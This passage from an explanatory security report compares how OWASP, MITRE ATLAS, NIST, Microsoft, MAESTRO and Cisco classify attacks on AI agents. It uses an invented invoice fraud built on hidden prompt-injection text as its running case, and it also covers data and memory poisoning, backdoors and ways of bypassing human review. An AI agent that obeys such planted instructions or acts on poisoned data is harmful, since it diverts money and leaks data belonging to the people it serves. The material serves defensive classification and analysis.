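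The number of public records doesn't show whether defences are good or attacks are rare, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose attackers email 10,000 invoices with hidden instructions in a year. Filters and well-trained models stop 98%, so 200 change what an agent does. Limits on the agents' permissions make 160 of those harmless, which leaves 40 losses. The victims trace 20 of these to the email and report two, so the public databases gain two records. If attackers send only 200 such invoices, no filter or model stops any of them, and everything else stays the same, the databases also gain two records.

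### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't, or predict less strongly. The table lists a possible test for each.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Defences stop the attacks | Logs of attempts and successes from companies with strong and weak defences | Many attempts everywhere, but far more successes where defences are weak |
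| The databases record product flaws | Prompt injection's share of the records, counted separately for each database | A much larger share among reported harms than among product flaws |
| One label hides the cause | A random sample of the records in which people mark every cause and effect | Prompt injection in many records that the classifiers filed elsewhere |
| Victims don't report | Confidential surveys, or the files of insurers and banks that investigated losses | Many cases that no public database contains |
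| Attackers rarely use the method | Decoy agents with mailboxes that outsiders can write to | Few malicious instructions arriving |

Several explanations could be true at once, so it would be useful to measure the size of each effect. The logs would be the hardest to get because companies would have to agree on what counts as an attempt, and those with weak defences are the least likely to keep good logs. Decoys are easier to run, but they would mostly catch attacks that criminals send in bulk and miss an email written for one company.

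OWASP could start with the second and third tests, because it already has the records. Splitting the counts by database requires no new information. For the labels, reading a random sample of 400 records would be enough to estimate the share that involves prompt injection to within about five percentage points, at 95% confidence. It would also give a first estimate of the classifiers' error rate. It would still miss some cases, since a reader can't find an injection in a record whose author never knew about the hidden text.

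## How do other taxonomies sort the same attacks?

OWASP's classifiers could only sort records under OWASP's own headings, and other organisations use different ones. MITRE ATLAS sorts what attackers do, NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks on models, Microsoft sorts the ways an agent can fail, the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO sorts parts of a system, and Cisco sorts attackers' objectives.

Each taxonomy classifies the fraud of 3 March differently. In that attack, hidden white text in an emailed invoice made the agent change a supplier's bank details and schedule a €9,400 payment to a fraudster.

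### What attackers do: ATLAS and NIST

MITRE ATLAS developed from a threat matrix that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations drew up in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). It follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in an attack, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which correspond to ones in ATT&CK. The other two are AI model access, which ranges from using a product built on the model to knowing its internals, and AI attack staging, which covers preparations such as poisoning the model or training a substitute to practise on.

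Outsiders can propose techniques, mitigations and case studies for ATLAS, and MITRE publishes updates every month. A phase of work that ended with the April 2026 updates produced more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 companies, five of them banks, for their part in that work.

Techniques also carry a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced in September 2025. "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked on realistic systems, and "realized" that attackers have used it in real incidents. The level shows how good the evidence for a technique is, but not how common the technique is.

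MITRE developed the first 14 agent techniques, counting sub-techniques, with Zenity and announced them in the same September update. In October 2025 it created a tactic for lateral movement, which means getting from one system into another. The tactic's definition describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

ATLAS treats the invoice fraud as a sequence. The email gives the fraudster initial access, the hidden text counts as execution, and the diverted payment is the impact. Execution fits poorly because MITRE defines it as running malicious code, whereas the PDF contains only an English sentence and the company's own code makes the change. Impact fits much better because its definition includes business processes that look fine but now serve the attacker's goals.

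A sequence helps defenders see where to interrupt an attack. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, it mapped attackers' behaviour to ATLAS and looked for choke points, the techniques that attackers rely on. In the invoice fraud, the choke point is the edit to the supplier's record. The fraudster could hide the same instruction in a contract or a purchase order. But the payment tool takes only a supplier number, an amount and a date, so the fraudster cannot send money to a new account without changing the record.

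NIST AI 100-2 describes an attack by its properties instead of its steps. The current edition, from March 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and the stage of the model's life when the attack happens. The goals are to make a system unavailable, make it behave wrongly (an integrity violation), extract private information and, for generative models, use the system for something its owner has forbidden. By these criteria, the invoice fraud is an indirect prompt injection at the deployment stage. The fraudster controls a document that the model reads, and the goal is an integrity violation.

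NIST adds attacks when it prepares a new edition, so its taxonomy changes much less often than ATLAS. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) points out that NIST says its terminology and definitions are not meant to be exhaustive.

### How an agent fails, and where: Microsoft and MAESTRO

Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* classifies failure modes, the ways in which an agent can go wrong. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their flaws, published version 1.0 in April 2025. According to the paper, the team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which people go through a system and ask how it could fail and what would follow. The team covered both safety and security, and considered expected future agents as well as existing ones.

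Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes seven new categories:

- agentic supply chain compromise, in which a third-party component brings in harmful instructions written in ordinary language
- goal hijacking, in which instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's goal
- inter-agent trust escalation, in which one agent claims an identity or permissions it doesn't have and another believes it
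- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer through its screen
- session context contamination, in which material from early in a session biases later steps
- abuse of MCP and plugins, for example through a poisoned tool description
- disclosure of the agent's capabilities or architecture

Microsoft added these categories after a year of attacking deployed agents. In its announcement, Microsoft says the tests confirmed some predictions from version 1.0 and falsified others, but doesn't specify which. It also cites outside events, including 99 CVEs for MCP-related software in 2025 and 336 malicious plugins in OpenClaw's marketplace. The announcement describes the red team's results in terms such as "high frequency" and gives no counts, so readers can't compare the categories precisely.

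The invoice fraud belongs under cross-domain prompt injection, a version 1.0 category for instructions that arrive in outside content. Microsoft's testers found this to be the most reliable way into a system. Goal hijacking fits too, because updating a supplier's details looks like a normal part of paying an invoice. If the agent worked from a screen instead of calling tools, the same white text could count as a visual attack.

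The fraudster's attack is a borderline case for the category of bypassing human review. Microsoft's testers exploited this failure more consistently than any other, for instance by wearing reviewers down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each seemed harmless. The fraudster simply asks for less than €10,000, so no one reviews the request.

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) sorts attacks by the layer of the system where they occur. Each layer is a part of the system with its own components. Huang (2025) presented the framework in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* on the Cloud Security Alliance's site in February 2025. IriusRisk's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling* lists the original seven layers as foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, security and compliance, the agent ecosystem, and evaluation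 and observability.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the Alliance released for open peer review on 22 June, expands these to ten layers in three domains. It follows a reference architecture from the Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026). In that architecture, the first domain covers infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, the second covers agency, environment and execution, and the third covers governance and accountability.

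The Alliance sets MAESTRO's layers, but each team finds the threats itself by asking what could go wrong within and between them. *00 - Overview*, part of a guide to the method, says that MAESTRO complements rather than replaces OWASP's taxonomy of agent threats. The guide's page on the layers gives questions to ask. For evaluation and observability, these include whether anyone can trace an agent's decision from start to finish and whether human reviewers can keep up with the number of decisions.

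The invoice fraud involves at least four of the original layers. The hidden text enters through data operations, the agent framework turns the model's request into a tool call, the access rules under security and compliance permit the edit, and the monitoring raises no alarm.

### What attackers want: Cisco

Cisco launched its framework on 16 December 2025, according to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025). The first version had 19 objectives, divided into 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. The next level down is procedures, the exact steps and tools of an attack, which Cisco doesn't try to list because they change too quickly. The framework also has separate taxonomies for MCP threats, supply-chain threats and harmful content. Cisco's researchers maintain the framework and its taxonomies, and say they will add threats as new ones emerge or theoretical ones become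 real.

Chang and colleagues define an objective as the attacker's ultimate goal or motive. Their first objective, goal hijacking, doesn't really fit that definition. The person behind the fake invoice wants €9,400, and redirecting the agent is only a means of getting it. Chang and colleagues also list each technique under one objective, although they acknowledge that many serve several. For example, they list an injection that spreads between agents under goal hijacking, but it can also lead to data theft or wider permissions.

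Cisco published a second version about nine months after the launch. *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the goal hijacking objective now covers both prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Researchers often disagreed about how to classify difficult cases, and Cisco found that separating the two made its detection less reliable. The techniques listed under the objective still record where the input came from.

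Cisco has also added an objective called agentic autonomy failures, for agents that go off course without any identifiable outside instruction. If a poisoned document redirects the agent, the case stays under goal hijacking, so the invoice fraud belongs there. To classify cases consistently, Cisco has written detailed specifications for its categories, with examples of what falls just inside and just outside each one, and has AI models apply them.

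### One fraud in six lists

None of these organisations has classified this invented fraud, so the table entries are based on their definitions. A reader could reasonably dispute some of the entries.

| Taxonomy | Unit | Entries for the invoice fraud | What they bring out | What they hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 (2026) | Risk | Prompt injection; excessive agency | The hidden text and the agent's needless permission | The order of events |
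| MITRE ATLAS (2026.07) | Tactic and technique | Initial access, execution and impact, with indirect prompt injection as the main technique | The steps and where to interrupt them | Whether the agent needed permission to edit bank details |
| NIST AI 100-2 (March 2025) | Attack on a model | Indirect prompt injection, with an integrity goal, control of a document and the deployment stage | How little access the fraudster needs | The accounting system and the payment |
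| Microsoft (version 2.0) | Failure mode | Cross-domain prompt injection; goal hijacking | How a false instruction passes for part of the job | The kind and size of the loss |
| MAESTRO (original version; 2.0 is a review draft) | Layer | Data operations; agent frameworks; security and compliance; evaluation and observability | Where the company could add a check | What the fraudster did and wanted |
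| Cisco (version 2) | Attacker's objective | Goal hijacking | That the new instruction came from outside | The permission that let the fraud succeed |

Five of the six rows include some form of prompt injection, if Cisco's goal hijacking counts. The lists share contributors, so this agreement is weaker evidence of the problem's importance than it looks. Microsoft helped start ATLAS, and Zenity has contributed to ATLAS and backs OWASP's project. Cisco says on the product page for its *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* that it co-developed the standards its entries are mapped to, and names NIST, ATLAS and OWASP.

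### Why the entries don't translate one to one

Prompt injection is a technique, the agent's needless permission is a weakness, and the lost €9,400 is a harm. Each list has entries for only some of these. ATLAS has no tactic equivalent to excessive agency because the company, not the attacker, grants the permission. No single MAESTRO layer corresponds to prompt injection because each layer is one part of the system, and hidden text passes through several.

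If the agent in this fraud couldn't edit supplier records, the hidden text might still fool the model, but the accounting system would reject the change. OWASP's prompt injection entry would still apply, but its excessive agency entry would not, at least for this permission. In ATLAS, the fraud would stop before impact. NIST's classification would stay the same, because the fraudster's goal and abilities would be the same.

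Suppose the agent's permission is restored, but the hidden text tells it to leak another supplier's prices through an image link in its daily summary. The technique is the same, but because the harm is different, the attacker's goal in NIST's taxonomy changes from integrity to privacy, and the ATLAS tactic changes from impact to exfiltration. OWASP's entry for sensitive information disclosure applies, while Cisco's entry is still goal hijacking.

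One technique can lead to several harms, and one harm can follow from several techniques, so a one-to-one table cannot represent how they relate. Arora and Hastings (2025) had the same problem when they checked their seven-layer framework against ATLAS in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*. Eight of the 12 tactics they mapped fell into two layers each, and the infrastructure layer corresponded to five tactics.

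Some names also mean different things in different taxonomies. OWASP uses "excessive agency" for a flaw in how a developer sets up an application, and the invoice agent has that flaw before any email arrives. Cisco uses the term for an agent exceeding its authority without an outside instruction. The invoice fraud therefore counts as excessive agency in OWASP's list but not in Cisco's. Microsoft uses "goal hijacking" for one pattern of attack, while Cisco uses it for every kind of prompt injection and jailbreak.

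These differences make it unreliable to compare totals across lists. The same fraud counts as two entries in OWASP's list, three tactics in ATLAS and one objective in Cisco's taxonomy. OWASP's appendix of mappings helps only a little, because ATLAS is the only one of these five taxonomies it includes.

A company that reports to several audiences would do better to record the facts first. For the invoice fraud, these are where the text came from, which tool the agent called, which permission allowed the edit, who could have stopped it and how much money was lost. The company can use that record to work out the entries for any of the lists. Working out the facts from an entry is much harder, because a report that gives only "goal hijacking" doesn't show whether any money moved.

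### Cisco's criticisms of ATLAS

Cisco wants to replace these separate taxonomies with one framework. Chang and colleagues argue that ATLAS and the OWASP list are limited in their coverage of the full AI lifecycle, agents, and the harmful content that attacks can produce. They rate ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP's lists, industry frameworks and their own framework on seven dimensions. ATLAS gets a "yes" only for AI security, a "partial" for lifecycle and supply chain, and a "no" for content safety, multi-agent systems and tools, multimodal systems (those that handle images or sound as well as text), and unified integration.

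The "no" for multi-agent systems and tools was already hard to defend in December 2025, three months after MITRE announced its first agent techniques, and it is harder to defend now. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, and 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques by November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026) gives 170 techniques in August 2026, probably including sub-techniques. Not all of the growth concerns agents, but version 2026.07 labels techniques that apply to "Agentic AI".

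Part of the criticism may still hold, because Cisco's rating combines two different subjects, agents that use tools and groups of agents that pass work to one another. None of the 16 tactic definitions in ATLAS mentions agents delegating to other agents, although individual techniques may cover it. Microsoft, by comparison, has a category for false claims between agents.

Cisco's rating of ATLAS for multimodal systems seems too harsh. MITRE's definition of model access includes access to the physical place where a system collects its data, and its definition of initial access mentions sensor platforms, so neither is limited to text. But ATLAS doesn't organise its tactics by type of data, which may explain Cisco's rating.

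Cisco's "no" for ATLAS on content safety is fair. All 16 ATLAS tactic definitions begin with "The adversary", so ATLAS doesn't cover a chatbot that produces hate speech without being attacked. MITRE chose that scope, though, and a company can use another list for harmful content. Cisco's "partial" for lifecycle is also reasonable, since ATLAS covers poisoned training data and attacks on running systems but arranges them by stage of attack rather than stage of development.

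Cisco is proposing a rival to the frameworks it rates, and it sells AI security products. Its framework is the only one with a "yes" in all seven rows, and several of the rows match the framework's own design principles. "Unified integration", for example, largely measures whether a framework is meant to do what Cisco's does. The "yes" that Cisco gave itself for agents also looks generous in hindsight. Chang and colleagues were still planning a separate taxonomy for agents when they published the ratings, and Cisco had to add an objective for agents that go wrong on their own in the second version.

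That addition points to a more serious gap in ATLAS than most of those in Cisco's original table. If the invoice agent overwrote a supplier's account number without any hidden text or fraudster, the supplier would still go unpaid. The case could count as excessive agency in Cisco's second version if the agent had exceeded its authority, but ATLAS has no tactic for it.

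## How do the lists classify prompt injection?

OWASP, NIST and MITRE all have entries for prompt injection, the technique used in the fraud of 3 March. Their definitions differ on whether it requires an attacker and on how it relates to jailbreaks.

### Three definitions

OWASP has widened its definition of prompt injection beyond deliberate attacks. In the 2023 edition, *LLM01* described an attacker who manipulates a model through crafted inputs. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* also covered accidental direct injection, in which a user unintentionally types something that triggers unexpected behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the 2026 definition covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious actors.

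Respan, which sells testing software for agents, paraphrases the rest of the 2026 definition in its guide to the list. The table shows that paraphrase alongside the definitions in NIST's AI 100-2 (2025) and MITRE's ATLAS.

| | OWASP (2026) | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A user, or someone with the user's access path, supplies the input | The attacker is the main user and adds instructions to more trusted ones, such as the system prompt | An adversary injects prompts as a user of the model |
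| Indirect injection | The model takes in outside content that the user neither wrote nor saw | The attacker changes documents, web pages or other resources that the model reads while running | An adversary injects prompts through a separate data channel, such as a database or website |
| Other kinds | None | None | Triggered injection, which a user's action or an event sets off |
| Jailbreaking | A subset of direct injection | A kind of "direct prompting attack", a class that also includes direct injection | Direct injection may aim at harmful content |
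| Attacker required? | No | Yes | Yes |

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in a 2023 paper. The attacker needs access only to something the model will read, not to the chat window. OWASP's first edition, published later that year, distinguished between direct and indirect injection. Its entry covered instructions in websites and files, so SC Media's description of the 2023 definition as relatively narrow and closely linked to jailbreaks is true only of the direct half. In one of the entry's examples, a job applicant hides text in a résumé, and the model that summarises it for a recruiter describes the applicant as excellent.

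The distinction works best for chatbots, where it is obvious who the user is. The invoice agent has no user in that sense, because an incoming email starts each run. The fraudster's email counts as indirect under NIST's definition. OWASP's 2026 wording is less clear, because the agent normally gets its input from a shared mailbox that anyone can write to. Indirect is probably still the better label, because nobody at the company wrote or saw the hidden text.

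ATLAS has a third kind for such cases, *Triggered*, in which an action or event in the victim's environment sets off the injection. MITRE says these injections often target agents and that the malicious text may already be in the environment. The March email fits this description because its arrival starts the agent, but it also fits ATLAS's definition of indirect injection. An attack can be both, since "indirect" refers to the route the text takes and "triggered" to what sets it off.

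The lists differ on whether prompt injection requires an attacker, which affects how a company records an honest mistake. Suppose a real supplier prints a line on its invoices, meant for human readers, telling customers to disregard earlier payment terms and pay within seven days. The company's agent obeys it and brings forward every payment. OWASP's 2026 definition covers this case because the input changed the agent's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend. NIST's and MITRE's definitions would not, because both describe what an attacker does.

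OWASP's broad definition suits developers, who face the same flaw regardless of who wrote the text, but its limits are unclear. A smudged scan that makes an agent misread an amount is also input with an unintended effect, yet it contains no instruction, and most people would classify it as misinformation.

### Is jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection?

In 2023, OWASP treated "direct prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" as two names for the same thing. By 2025, it classified jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker gets the model to ignore its safety protocols entirely. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy also classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. The software developer Simon Willison called this a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*.

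NIST's 2025 edition partly addresses his objection. Its class of direct prompting attacks covers any attack by the system's main user, including jailbreaks. Direct prompt injection is a narrower group within that class, in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones. Jailbreaks and direct prompt injection still overlap, since one of NIST's examples of prompt injection is a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt.

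Jailbreaking and prompt injection can each occur without the other. Someone who talks a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden advice has jailbroken it, but there were no developer's instructions to override. The invoice fraud was prompt injection without jailbreaking. The fraudster had no safety rule to get round, because model makers don't train their models to refuse to update a supplier's bank details, which clerks do all the time.

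The distinction matters because the remedies come from different people. OWASP's 2025 entry says that developers can reduce prompt injection with safeguards in the system prompt and in how the application handles input, while preventing jailbreaks takes continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. The invoice company rents its model, so it has to leave those updates to the model's maker. It also can't rely on a good result in a jailbreak test, because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still follow a polite instruction about a bank account.

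Merging the categories, as Cisco did, can still be practical because a filter can block a hostile message without classifying it. But a company choosing a model for an agent should ask for separate results for each category.

### One channel for instructions and data

Databases once had a similar problem with SQL injection, where a program builds a database command by joining its own text to something a visitor typed. If the invoice company's supplier lookup worked this way, an attacker could submit a supplier name with a quotation mark in the right place, followed by a command. The database would treat the quotation mark as the end of the name and run the rest.

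The parameterised query solved this. The program sends the command with an empty placeholder and supplies the name separately. Because the database has already identified the command, it treats anything in the placeholder as a name, even if it looks like an instruction, so programmers don't have to guess what an attacker might type.

A language model has no such placeholder, because everything in the context window reaches it as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. NIST traces many security vulnerabilities in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data, and notes the similarity to the flaw behind SQL injection.

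Applications label each part of the model's input by role, such as developer text, user text or tool result. In 2023, OWASP recommended marking untrusted content. These labels influence how the model treats the text but don't guarantee it, unlike a placeholder in a database query, which forces the database to treat the input as data.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, describes roles as switches that people control in an otherwise continuous system. A database either runs a piece of text as a command or doesn't, whereas a model can give a sentence more or less weight as an instruction. The paper therefore warns that innocuous-looking text can subtly shift a model's state. A filter that looks for commands would catch little of this text. The paper predicts that defence will remain a game of whack-a-mole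 unless models achieve what it calls genuine role perception, which leaves open the possibility that better models could help.

Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that people initially hoped to prevent prompt injection the way programmers prevent SQL injection, but they based that hope on only a general sense of how the models worked. The hope proved false, and he says the common view now is that prompt injection is unavoidable.

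The comparison therefore holds for the cause but not for the remedy. SQL injection persists where a programmer forgot to use a parameterised query, whereas prompt injection can happen even when the programmer has taken every available precaution. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation "lowers probability without reaching zero". According to HackerDNA, a security training site, OWASP acknowledges at the start of its prevention advice in the 2026 edition that no reliable method exists.

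Parameterised queries are still useful in the code around the model. If the invoice agent's supplier lookup uses one, nothing the model writes can turn into a database command. The agent can still request the wrong change through the proper tool, as it did in March.

### What the 2026 edition added

The 2026 entry gives more attention to instructions in images, audio and video. The 2025 entry had already described instructions hidden in an image that accompanies harmless text, and MITRE's *Indirect* covers multimedia as well as text. Respan's paraphrase of the 2026 definition also lists tool output, the model's intermediate reasoning and persistent memory as places where injected input can appear.

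This matters to the invoice company because many suppliers send scans. A filter that searches email text for suspicious sentences will miss one in a photograph of an invoice, but a model that reads images can read it. The company would have to check the image too, or make sure that nothing the model reads there can change a bank account.

OWASP also stressed that injected text can persist. MITRE notes that the effects of an injection can last throughout a session with a model. The 2026 edition goes further, Invicti explains, because text that an agent saves to memory affects every later session that reads it. If the March email had also made the agent save a note about the supplier's new bank, the company would have had to find and delete the note as well as the email. Such a note could also count as memory poisoning, a form of data poisoning.

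The third addition is the larger effects an injection can have when the model has tools. Pete Pickerill of the software company Liquibase told ReversingLabs that a manipulated chatbot can produce an embarrassing response, while a manipulated agent can take harmful action. The 2023 entry already included the example of a web page that makes an assistant delete its user's emails. Agents have since made the problem more common.

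OWASP put all of this into the existing entry. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that adding thin new categories would fragment the list with no benefit.

### How to read a success rate

If no defence brings the probability of a successful injection to zero, a company needs to know how high it is. Measurements come from public competitions, in which people try to make agents break their rules, and from tests that model makers publish in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The percentages depend heavily on what the testers counted.

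The number of attempts matters most. In an example with invented figures, a hidden instruction changes the invoice agent's behaviour 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent. A fraudster who sends 100 emails has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. With a better model, where the instruction works only 0.1% of the time, the chance falls to about 10%. But emails cost almost nothing, and sending 1,000 brings the chance back to about 63%.

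Real attempts aren't independent. A text that a model has ignored once will probably fail again, so sending 100 copies achieves less than the formula predicts. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the text may do better. A test that only replays old attacks can therefore make a model look safer than it would be against a persistent attacker.

Competitions can also yield two very different success rates from the same data. Suppose contestants make 1,000 attempts against each of ten agents and succeed 200 times in all, at least once against every agent. The success rate per attempt is 2%, but the share of agents broken is 100%. The higher figure is more relevant to a company whose agent pays invoices, because it reflects what a crowd can do with plenty of time, while the lower one includes beginners' careless first tries.

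The measured rate also depends on whether testers count an injection as successful when the model requests the wrong tool call or only when that call goes through. Removing the invoice agent's permission to edit supplier records would leave the first rate unchanged but reduce the second to zero for this fraud. A rate measured on a model alone therefore can't be carried over to an application with its own permissions and checks.

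### A cause listed beside its effects

OWASP's list includes both prompt injection and some of its consequences. Infosecurity Magazine says prompt injection can lead to other harms, including the disclosure of sensitive information, which is the next entry on the list. In one of OWASP's examples from 2023, text on a web page makes a model leak the user's conversation through an image link.

That event is prompt injection by its cause and sensitive information disclosure by its result. It is also improper output handling, because the application displayed the image without checking its address.

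NIST has the same problem but deals with it openly, by listing some attacks under several goals. This works in a taxonomy of attacks, where repetition only makes the document longer, but in a ranked list of ten, every repeated entry would take the place of another subject.

OWASP has good reasons to keep prompt injection as one entry. The attacks have a single cause, the shared context window, and a developer who understands it can recognise the problem in an email, a contract or a tool's output. A list with a separate entry for each channel would soon be out of date, since applications keep adding channels. Attackers can also switch channels, for instance from an email to a contract.

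The case for splitting prompt injection by entry point is that different people control the channels. The company's mail administrator can filter attachments, the purchasing department decides who may add notes to an order, and an outside supplier may write a tool's description. Putting "prompt injection" on a list of tasks doesn't make clear which of them should act. Direct and indirect attacks also have different victims. A customer who makes a chatbot swear mostly embarrasses its owner, while a stranger can use an email to misuse the company's permissions. MITRE's sub-techniques partly make this split, but they overlap. A list of channels would overlap too, because an emailed scan of an invoice is both an attachment and an image.

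Splitting prompt injection by effect would help managers, who need to compare a leaked price list with a loss of €9,400. OWASP's list for agents goes some way toward this with its entry "agent goal hijack". But if injection appeared only under its effects, a developer could fix the leak and leave the same route open to payment fraud.

Both kinds of detail are more useful in an incident record than in the list itself. Five sources of text (users, emails, retrieved documents, tool results and memory) and NIST's four goals give 20 combinations, too many for a top ten. A record with one field for the source and another for the goal covers them all with nine labels. The company would record the March fraud as "email" and "integrity", and an email that made the agent leak another supplier's prices as "email" and "privacy". It could then count its injections as one group and still see which channel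 to secure first.

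## How do the lists classify data poisoning?

Data poisoning means tampering with a model's training data, or with data that an application stores and later reads, to change how the model or application behaves. Several entries on OWASP's LLM list and its list for agents can apply to poisoned data, and they overlap because each is defined by a different feature of the attack.

### From training data poisoning to data and model poisoning

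In version 1.1 of the 2023 list, OWASP's entry on training data poisoning covered pre-training data (the huge collection of general text from which a model first learns), fine-tuning data (which developers use to adapt an existing model to a particular job), and the process of turning text into embeddings.

Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* overstates the change in the 2025 edition when it describes the entry as extending from training to fine-tuning and retrieval, since fine-tuning was there from the start. The clearer addition was the model itself, which OWASP put into the entry's name. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that a model from a shared repository can contain malicious code that runs when someone loads the file. It also warns of backdoors, hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a trigger appears in the input.

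Invicti and Mend.io both say the entry absorbed "fine-tuning subversion" in 2026, but neither explains the term. The entry already covered tampered fine-tuning data, so the phrase presumably refers to misuse of the fine-tuning process itself, such as training away a model's safeguards. HackerDNA says the 2026 entry also covers retrieval and any system that keeps learning from unchecked content.

Under OWASP's 2026 definition, data poisoning can happen without an attacker. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* quotes the definition as covering cases where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts". If the invoice company fine-tuned a model on 5,000 old invoices, and a faulty script had swapped the account numbers on 300 of them, this would count as poisoning.

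NIST sorts poisoning mainly by what the attacker wants. Availability poisoning makes a model worse in general, targeted poisoning changes its output for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes its output only when a trigger is present. An attacker who tampered with the company's fine-tuning data could make the model misread account numbers on most invoices, on one supplier's invoices, or only on invoices with a certain phrase in the footer. NIST's fourth class, model poisoning, is defined by what the attacker tampers with rather than by the goal.

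NIST's distinction matters for testing, and OWASP's single entry doesn't make it. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal a model that misreads most invoices. It would catch the targeted attack only if the test set included that supplier, and the backdoor only if a tester used the trigger phrase. A test that measures the wrong thing can miss even fairly broad damage. Vectra AI describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Their 1.3-billion-parameter models produced 7.2% more harmful completions than the baseline but did as well as clean models on standard benchmarks.

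### Where the poison sits and when it works

The table sorts poisoning by where and when it occurs. Memory and context poisoning is on OWASP's list for agents, and the other entries are on the 2026 LLM list.

| Location of the tampered material | When it takes effect | How to undo it | OWASP entries that can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | After the model's release, perhaps only when a trigger appears | Retrain or replace the model | Data and model poisoning; supply chain if a third party provided the data |
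| Fine-tuning data | Once the company uses the adapted model | Clean the data and fine-tune the original model again | Data and model poisoning; supply chain if a third party provided the data |
| Model files | On loading, if the file contains malicious code; otherwise when the model runs | Replace the file, and clean the computer if code ran | Supply chain; data and model poisoning |
| Document stores used for retrieval | The next time the application fetches the document | Correct or delete the document | Data and model poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses; memory and context poisoning |
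| Agent memory | In a later run that reads the note | Delete the note and anything the agent derived from it | Memory and context poisoning; vector and embedding weaknesses if the agent searches its memory by similarity |

Data and model poisoning covers tampering, supply chain covers where a component came from, and vector and embedding weaknesses cover one kind of search. Memory and context poisoning covers what an agent reads or carries from one run to the next. A single case can fall under several of these entries. If a company downloads a public set of sample invoices for fine-tuning and someone has altered 50 of them, both supply chain and poisoning apply. The company then has to inspect the invoices as well as vet the publisher, because an honest publisher may not have noticed the tampering.

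A malicious file can attack a computer without changing what a model does. Vectra AI describes a repository that topped the trending models on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in May 2026. Its loading program installed software that steals passwords. In July, an intruder at Hugging Face used a malicious dataset to run code on a computer that processed the dataset. Neither attack relied on a model learning anything, so both fit better under supply chain than under poisoning, although OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry also mentions model files that run malicious code.

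### Poison in a document store

According to HackerDNA, vector and embedding weaknesses affect any application that searches by similarity before it fills the context window. The application turns a question into an embedding and fetches the documents whose embeddings are closest. An attacker who can add a document can therefore write it so that its embedding is close to that of a particular question. HackerDNA says many such attacks work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious.

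Researchers presented PoisonedRAG, an attack on RAG knowledge bases, at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Vectra AI reports that five malicious texts per target question were enough for a 90% success rate in a knowledge base of millions of texts. The texts present a false answer as fact, so they don't need to give the model instructions. The attack works when the model relies on retrieved text, as it normally should in a RAG application. The result applies to questions the attackers picked in advance, not to every answer drawn from the knowledge base.

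The lists classify the poisoning of knowledge bases differently. NIST discusses it as a technique of indirect prompt injection. MITRE's ATLAS lists RAG poisoning as a separate technique, whose definition covers false or misleading information as well as injected instructions. OWASP's appendix of mappings connects its poisoning entry to ATLAS only at the level of tactics, according to Vectra AI, so it doesn't show a company that uses both lists where the attack belongs.

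OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry recommends keeping user-supplied information in a vector database, which applications search by similarity, so that developers can correct it without retraining the model. This makes poisoned data easier to remove, but also lets it take effect sooner, because a tampered document can influence the next answer. The application also has to deal with vector and embedding weaknesses.

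### How many poisoned documents does a large model need?

Earlier research on pre-training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The researchers included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

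The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The team trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. It mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran every combination three times.

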